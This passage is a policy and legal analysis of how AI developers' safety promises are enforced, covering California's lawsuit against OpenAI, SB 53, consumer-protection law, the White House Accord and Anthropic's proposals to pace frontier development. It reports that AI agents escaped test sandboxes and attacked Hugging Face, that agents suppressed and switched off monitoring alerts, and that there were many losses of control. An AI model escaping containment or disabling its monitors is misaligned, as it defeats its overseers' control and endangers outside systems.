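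The Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI more discretion than the complaint suggests. It contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one. OpenAI's promise to use tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It never states outright that a system card will give a model's tier. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI can plausibly argue that its older ratings give the public much the same information as the tiers would.

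Loss of control is a stronger basis for the complaint. According to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so no older rating could replace the missing tier. OpenAI writes in the newer document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 seems to require a published summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI also left this assessment out of the system cards for models it released around and after the July break-out.

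If a court agreed and treated each release as one violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. That would be trivial for OpenAI, but a ruling could settle how much a company has to do when its framework contains phrases like "where appropriate", which would affect every other developer. The Midas Project can't ask for such a ruling. But California sued OpenAI in November, so a judge may soon have to decide what the company's assurances committed it to.

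### Federal opposition to the state laws

These duties could disappear before a court has interpreted them. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. In August 2026, KPMG said it was still unclear whether the federal government would challenge them.

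In March the White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warned that an override could affect the RAISE Act before it takes effect. Anthropic opposes an override of this kind, arguing that Congress should displace state law only with a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in the company's own proposals.

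Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. California can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois also requires any federal substitute to include audits as rigorous as its own.

If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the frameworks would probably stay on the companies' websites, since the EU would still require them. But an American developer that ignored its framework would again answer mainly to its customers, its employees and the press, unless it had also broken an older law.

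## When safety statements become grounds for a lawsuit

A developer can end up in court over a safety promise without breaking an AI law. American bans on deceptive business practices predate chatbots, and they apply to claims about AI as they do to claims about any other product. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, needed no AI statute to accuse Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled and agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support. By the end of September 2026, the FTC was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

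### What a deception claim needs

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC treats something as deceptive if it meets three tests:

1. The company said, did or left out something that is likely to mislead people.
2. The people it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do, such as whether they buy the product.

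The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, so a customer who feels misled has to sue under a different law.

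California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and any one of the three is enough for liability. Ordinary fraud requires a knowing falsehood and a victim who relied on it, but a practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of almost any other law.

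A private plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) must have lost money or property. The California Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone did, and can ask for an injunction and a civil penalty for each violation, as the office did in a suit against Hyundai.

Other states have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office says the company sold ChatGPT while "falsely assuring users it was safe". According to the privacy group EPIC, Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance.

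In 2002, California's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's public defense of working conditions at its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. An activist named Marc Kasky had sued over the company's press releases and letters, which Nike said were part of a public debate. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. An AI developer might similarly argue that consumer law doesn't apply to its safety framework because the framework isn't a conventional advertisement. But a developer's account of how it tests its models looks quite similar to Nike's statements, at least when customers are part of the audience.

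### Puffery

Courts don't hold companies to puffery, which is a claim so vague or subjective that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in town". A measurable claim doesn't count as puffery. In 1997, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that advertisements promising "50% less mowing" with a type of grass were not puffery.

Three statements from AI developers show where the line probably falls. After California sued OpenAI, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri wrote, "We take misalignment seriously". This is almost certainly puffery, because there is no agreed measure of seriousness. Courts have excused similar language even in formal documents. In 2017 the same appeals court found that Hewlett-Packard's published ethics code was "inherently aspirational", so shareholders couldn't sue for securities fraud just because the chief executive had violated it.

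The second statement is procedural. In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Anyone with access to the records could check whether outsiders had tested a model, but the commitment sets no standard for how thorough the testing must be. A developer that advertised this commitment but used no outside testers would be in legal trouble, though hiring a single consultant for an afternoon might well be enough to avoid it.

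Breaking a promise to run safety tests doesn't make the promise a lie, because the company may have fully intended to keep it before circumstances changed. A plaintiff would have a much better case if the company never meant to run the tests, or kept telling people it ran them after it had stopped.

The third statement is factual because it describes something the company had already done. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote, "We have activated the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment and Security Standards", and its policy explained what those standards required. There is no sign that the statement was false. But if important controls had been missing that day, a court could have compared the statement with Anthropic's records, and good intentions would have been a weak defence.

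The factual statement is the most useful of the three to the public and the riskiest for the company that makes it.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California opened an investigation in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, its business arm OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 people or companies that the state has yet to name.

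The complaint from the California Attorney General's Office calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading:

- that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight;
- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- that these safeguards included robust monitoring of its models;
- that its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, were strong enough to keep a model from escaping and causing damage.

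The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections from experimental models that it builds into its released ones. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, which makes a voluntary policy part of the evidence in a case about deception.

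No court has ruled on any of this. If the allegations hold up, the assurance about sandboxes looks like the state's strongest evidence, because it is close to a factual claim and the agents did escape. But one escape doesn't prove that the assurance was misleading. OpenAI could argue that it promised sensible precautions without guaranteeing they would work. "Appropriate safeguards" is nearly puffery by itself, though a court would consider the overall impression the statements gave.

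OpenAI could also argue that hardly anybody picks a chatbot because of how the company tests unreleased models. The argument isn't hopeless, but California's Supreme Court was unsympathetic to a similar one in 2011, when it let buyers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." The court accepted that some people care how and where a company makes its products, even when that doesn't affect how well they work. Business customers that give OpenAI's agents access to their computers have a more practical reason to care about the company's testing.

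Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites two of them. In early October OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing also comes from OpenAI, which gave it to the Attorney General's office.

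#### The nuisance claim

The state's other main claim, that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance, doesn't depend on anyone having believed OpenAI. In California, a public nuisance is roughly something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears runaway agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks.

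In its complaint, California notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps the state argue that the attack was foreseeable. A California appeals court took a similar approach in 2017 when it held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But the lead paint was already on the walls of those homes, whereas much of the harm California fears from OpenAI hasn't happened.

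#### Remedies

California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted misleading communications, the total could be enormous. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A company may therefore owe far more if it repeats a false assurance in thousands of places. Even so, OpenAI probably has most reason to fear the injunction, because it could give a judge a say in how the company tests its models.

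#### Where SB 53 fits

The complaint's title cites the UCL and a Civil Code section on nuisance, but not SB 53. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide for compliance staff, describes the suit as a UCL case rather than one under an AI statute. The state's claims don't depend on SB 53, though it could still come up because the "unlawful" part of the UCL can draw on other laws.

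The older law, the UCL, is a good one to lead with because, unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for statements made in good faith and isn't limited to catastrophic risks. But a victory under the UCL might leave questions about what SB 53 requires unanswered, including those in The Midas Project's complaints.

#### The alleged obstruction

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

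OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He said that since the Hugging Face incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

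Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests, and if nobody in the industry knows how to prevent such incidents, it is harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless. But this doesn't rebut the deception claim. If OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes were secure and they weren't, the statement was false even if other companies' sandboxes were also weak.

### The suit against five developers

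Four days before California sued, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) filed their own case in the same court. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but they use the companies' statements in nearly opposite ways.

| | California | The four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
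| Main legal basis | UCL and public nuisance | UCL |
| Statements it relies on most | Assurances of safety | Warnings of catastrophe |
| What it says about them | They were misleading | They are correct |
| What it wants | Safer practices, penalties and profits | A halt to further development |

The nonprofits' complaint, filed under the name of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, opens with the July incident and then cites company leaders' statements about the dangers of AI. It quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November 10, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and adds that, unfortunately, "Defendants are not wrong."

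The nonprofits argue that the companies understand the danger, have no reliable way to control their systems, and keep building more powerful ones anyway. This argument fits the bans on unfair and unlawful practices in California's Unfair Competition Law better than its ban on fraudulent ones. The companies' safety assurances play a smaller part in the complaint, mostly as claims that incidents have discredited. For example, the complaint describes the environments from which OpenAI's agents escaped as "supposedly protected".

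LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the lawsuit's aim as halting further development, which goes far beyond asking OpenAI to improve its tests. A halt would also affect a developer that had kept every promise, because the plaintiffs object to the work itself.

The nonprofits face at least two obstacles that California doesn't. As private plaintiffs, they have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy it considered unlawful. The nonprofits may be able to argue something similar. They also need to persuade a judge to stop the main work of an entire industry under a general consumer law, which seems much less likely. Even a judge who fully agreed with them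 about the danger might think the decision belonged to a legislature.

Using warnings this way also gives developers an incentive to stop talking about the risks of their products, which would be unfortunate. Fear of investors' lawsuits limits how much they can leave out, at least when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's warning about insurance may protect the company from its shareholders even as the nonprofits quote the warning in court.

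### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that its leaders had promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and had then turned the organisation into a business that enriched themselves and Microsoft.

A founding mission is hard to turn into a legal duty. Musk had no signed contract in which OpenAI agreed to remain a nonprofit forever, so he relied on emails, conversations and the organisation's founding documents. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial and considered it a close question whether such material amounted to a binding commitment.

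Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial in spring 2026. His two main remaining claims against OpenAI and its leaders were breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a public purpose) and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at his expense). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

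The verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, but it does show why they are hard to enforce. An organisation can drift from its mission over several years, so a donor who sues early may have little to complain about, and one who waits for clear proof may miss the filing deadline. Most people who care about the mission can't sue, because they never donated.

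State attorneys general can enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf, and California's obtained concessions from OpenAI without a trial. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that the concessions came from a year and a half of investigation and negotiation and covered how OpenAI would use its charitable assets and prioritise safety. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

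The agreement is a much firmer basis for a claim than a mission statement, since the state wouldn't have to argue about what the public understood. But it didn't prevent the Hugging Face incident less than a year later. OpenAI's promise that a committee will review every model is only about procedure, so the company could keep it even if the committee missed something important.

### Firmer promises or vaguer ones?

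A promise is easier to believe if the company would be penalized for lying about it. In the model of when pledges hold, a lawsuit can raise the legal penalty. It can also raise the chance of detection, because a court can order a company to hand over records that no watchdog would otherwise see. But the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The best evidence for this second effect comes from Nike. After the 2002 ruling, the company withheld its next corporate responsibility report and cut back its public appearances in California. It settled with Kasky in 2003 for $1.5 million. In 2005 it published a new report and a list of the factories that made its products, which was more specific than anything critics had got from it before. So the threat of liability seems to have silenced Nike only temporarily. Nike also had a motive to make the damage look serious when it withheld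 the earlier report, since it was then asking the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling.

The evidence that liability makes AI developers' promises vaguer is mostly circumstantial. The main example is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks promise less than their voluntary ones, but the companies wrote the legal frameworks in response to new statutes, not lawsuits.

Lawyers and compliance advisers have noticed the risk. After California sued, Digital Compliance Bureau told companies to treat public descriptions of their controls as statements that a regulator could test against internal records. An article in the National Law Review about Florida's suit advised companies to close the gap between what they tell users and what they know internally. Both seem to recommend honesty, which is good advice. But a company can close the gap either by improving its safeguards or, much more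 cheaply, by deleting the sentence that describes them.

Some evidence supports the first effect too. The risk of a securities suit may help explain why Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold.

OpenAI's pause in training during the Florida case is weaker evidence. According to Headwaters Wire, California says in its complaint that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and that it ended on October 1. That is only six days, and the pause ended the day after California served its subpoena.

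The November lawsuits are only weeks old, so it's too early to tell how they will affect what developers promise. Much will depend on how the court separates factual claims from puffery. If it decides that only numbers and dates count as facts, lawyers will have a strong argument for removing them from safety statements. If it treats a phrase like "robust monitoring" as a claim OpenAI must be able to support, vague wording will also carry some risk, so developers will gain less by avoiding specifics.

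Deception law is harder to apply to a company that says nothing, because it mainly covers false statements and misleading half-truths. A developer that never described its sandboxes would be difficult to sue for misleading people about them, however badly it built them. But it could still face a nuisance claim, and a law could require it to publish an account of its tests.

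## How promises leave work and costs to governments and the public

Burden shifting happens when people rely on a developer's promise and are left with work, checks, risks or bills that the promise led them to think the developer would take on. Asking for regulation isn't the same thing, because governments were responsible for public safety long before AI companies promised anything, and a developer that asks for a law may just be asking them to do their job.

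Promises can leave work and costs to governments and the public when a government accepts a pledge and then sees less need for a law, or when a company does the manageable part of a job and hands over the rest. A promised breakthrough can also make precautions seem less urgent, even if nobody breaks a promise.

### A pledge in place of a law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026, is the clearest recent case of a government responding to danger with a pledge. The heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Despite its name, the Accord is about today's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers for AI.

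The signatories agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one by one:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
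3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Giving internal auditors a role is an improvement on paper, since most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded gave them none. Banks similarly have some people run risk controls and others check them.

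But a bank also has a government examiner who can read the auditors' work. None of the Accord's four layers sends an auditor's findings to the government or the public. The audit is also quite narrow. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), outsiders assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer could pass with weak controls if they work exactly as designed. The four layers also don't include a level of danger at which a company has to stop, although the Seoul commitments of 2024 at least called on companies to define one.

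Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no way of enforcing it was announced, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that it was very hard to bring someone in to examine such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused them. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims.

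The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required it. Their wording on regulation is weaker than that of the 2023 White House commitments, which the companies expected to last only until regulation replaced them.

It is hard to argue that the Accord displaced a federal law, though Duball calls it a stopgap for one. Legislation doesn't seem to have been close. Trump already opposed it, Congress was at an impasse, and nobody had the votes to pass it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

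The pledge may still make a future law less likely. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described it as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. For now, the Accord mainly gives opponents of regulation something to cite. If members of Congress later give it as their reason for voting against an audit requirement, that would be good evidence of burden shifting.

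It has given the companies little protection from the states. California's SB 53 remained in force, and the state sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing.

### What happened after the signing

Within days, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also to take part (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hashim and colleagues reported that the force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

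That instruction adds a deadline to the third layer of the Accord. It supports the view that voluntary pledges are early versions of law, because a government can more easily demand what companies have already said they will do. None of the six could easily object that outside audits were unworkable. The instruction also fits van Lente's promise-requirement cycle.

An instruction from the White House is much weaker than a statute. The same administration could withdraw it next year, and members of the public would have no obvious way to challenge an audit they thought was a sham. Checking whether auditors are competent and independent also takes work. If the government doesn't do it, the deadline will result in six contracts but not necessarily any useful information.

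Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised this problem two weeks before the signing, when several companies were already talking about giving evaluators access. In Huamani and Chan (2026), *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Tabassi calls such checks "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details. Tabassi also wants companies to keep investing in scientifically valid tests, without which regulation would be weaker. For example, an auditor can't verify that a model is aligned without a way to measure alignment.

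### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

Amodei distinguishes more than the other executives do between what his company will do and what he thinks governments should do. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued in June 2026 that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research. Three months later he called for the whole industry to slow down.

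*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI. The first is that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over many of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

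He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so they could have done little with the extra time. By 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would let in embedded evaluators to check whether it followed its own safety practices and to report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to make other companies do the same, but it could not carry out the other two steps by itself.

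The plan for international agreement starts with a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, and then moves on to testing models before release. Huamani and Chan explain that limits on AI self-improvement would be harder, and a broad slowdown or pause hardest of all. The measures that would gain the most time therefore depend most on other people.

In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements:

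- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- embedded evaluators would have employee-like access;
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the government would be able to pace the frontier, which includes blocking training that it considers too risky.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators. It would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the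 undertaking in full, including the words "as an experiment".

The law Anthropic wants Congress to pass would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait it is volunteering for. Version 3 of its RSP made the same split between Anthropic's own commitments and its proposals for others, turning the strictest security into a recommendation for the whole industry.

One could read this as a company taking the cheap part and leaving the expensive part to others. Investors don't seem to have thought the undertakings would be expensive, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But a share price reflects many things, and investors may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay.

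Anthropic took on a demanding commitment with the embedded evaluators before anyone required it, since few companies would want outsiders looking through their most valuable secrets. Once in place, the evaluators also make other people's promises easier to check. For example, a 14-day wait means little if nobody outside can see which model the researchers are using before it ends.

Amodei makes another promise in the same essay that attracted less attention. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is about as strong as a promise of restraint can get, but he doesn't say what evidence would change that belief, and Anthropic itself would judge the evidence.

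OpenAI has taken a somewhat different position on what needs government help. Sam Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. If he's right, companies could already be doing much of the work they ask governments to arrange.

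### How much time the delays buy

Outside forecasters have tried to estimate the effects of these promises. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks it falls well short. The group's median estimate is that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

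A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because only one company is delaying one stage of one model. Its smaller experiments and everyone else's work continue.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies again to each new AI model. It isn't much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

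Amodei's target is an extra year or two. In the model, each day of a 60-day waiting period adds 2.1 days. At that ratio, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the longest period he proposes for the law. The wait would probably need to be even longer, because the ratio falls as the wait grows (from 2.6 at 14 days to 2.1 at 60). So even if Congress passed the waiting period as he describes it, most of the extra year would have to come from the other principles or from other countries.

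These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days is unreliable. A short delay can also have benefits that the estimates don't capture. Anthropic wants to improve its security and alignment work during the six weeks, and a company that has practised waiting for 14 days may find it easier to wait for 60. Still, these promises have not given society much extra time.

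Häggström is much less forgiving. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car, and he compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Lifland's group would also prefer a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. A modest domestic slowdown might be enough if researchers need only another year or two, but the group thinks they need many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, which no company can sign.

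### What a company really can't do alone

Some safeguards need a state. A developer can't negotiate with China or inspect a foreign data centre. It would struggle to protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, even with a large security budget. A company that promised to do these things alone would be misleading people.

Competition is a more disputed excuse. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Their account of the pressure deserves some weight because they have inside knowledge and many of them would presumably profit if their employers kept racing.

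American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to take the obvious step of agreeing on a slower pace of development. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and it was written to prevent rivals from agreeing to produce less or release products later.

A concern for safety may not excuse an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that forbade members to discuss prices until a customer had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers had no authority to decide otherwise.

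There is also good reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate on safety, because it can be hard for outsiders to tell an agreement to develop a safeguard together from an agreement that nobody will introduce it first. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution-control technology to delay installing it. The carmakers, which had presented the agreement as a way of sharing useful inventions, settled the case that year without admitting wrongdoing.

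Governments can make exceptions to antitrust law. Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The government supervises such agreements, which is more work for the state but makes a hidden cartel less likely.

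Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to waivers of this kind. He wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for such a consequential technology "behind an antitrust waiver" (quoted in Huamani and Chan). Gomez has an interest in the matter, because Cohere would probably have to follow rules written by its larger rivals, but the carmakers' case suggests that his objection has merit.

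Competition law explains only part of what companies leave to governments. It is a serious obstacle to an agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI, but it doesn't stop a developer from delaying its own model, inviting evaluators in, publishing its test results or spending more on alignment, and Anthropic has done several of these.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal. Established companies often want regulation because it raises costs for newcomers, and they have more to gain from lobbying than any one member of the public has to lose.

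Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. On this reading, the companies are asking the government for a favour rather than handing it a burden, and the favour will hurt smaller developers and leave customers with fewer products to choose from.

Antitrust waivers would clearly favour large companies by letting a few firms coordinate their plans legally. A trillion-dollar company could also afford compulsory audits more easily than a new one could, although a revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 would exempt small developers.

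Other parts of the plan are an odd choice for a company that wants to capture its regulator. A company that leads in using AI to build AI has the most to lose from a compulsory wait before it can use its newest model. Two other demands are also evidence against capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages of the second essay in which Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. An industry writing its own rules would surely have first asked for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

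A rule can be good even if some of its supporters have selfish motives. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers sold alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. Amodei may likewise be acting on principle while some of his shareholders support the same rules for profit. This is a reason to look at who gains from each provision, and by that test the waivers look much worse than the waiting period.

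Capture and burden shifting can also happen together. A law could require audits so expensive that they keep small companies out, while large companies choose lenient auditors. This would reduce competition without making the public much safer.

### Waiting for a promised solution

A promised technology can weaken action now without anyone intending it. The best evidence comes from climate policy. In 2020 Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University published a history of climate targets in *Nature Climate Change*. They divided it into five phases and looked at which technologies people were promising in each:

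| Period | What the targets measured | Technologies people were promising |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Rio summit of 1992 | A stable climate | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, larger natural carbon sinks |
| Around the Kyoto summit of 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, capturing carbon at power plants |
| Around the Copenhagen summit of 2009 | Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | Carbon capture combined with burning plants for energy |
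| The years that followed | A total budget for emissions | Various ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air |
| Since the Paris summit of 2015 | Global temperature | Large-scale carbon removal and possibly reflecting sunlight |

McLaren and Markusson argue that each new promise made it easier to put off cutting emissions. The targets also changed in ways that made room for the promises. A temperature target for 2100 leaves much more room for a technology that doesn't exist yet than a percentage cut by a certain year does, because a country can emit too much now and plan to remove the excess later. They call the result "policy prevarication".

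Economic models played an important part. Many of them look for the cheapest way to reach a target and treat costs in the distant future as smaller than the same costs today. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions now costs $50, and that removing a tonne from the air in 50 years will cost $300. If the model discounts future costs by 5% a year, the later removal counts as

$300 ÷ 1.05^50 ≈ $26

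Waiting looks like the better deal even though it costs six times as much and depends on a technology that may never work at that scale. Most of the politicians who use the model's results won't see the assumption, because it is built into the model.

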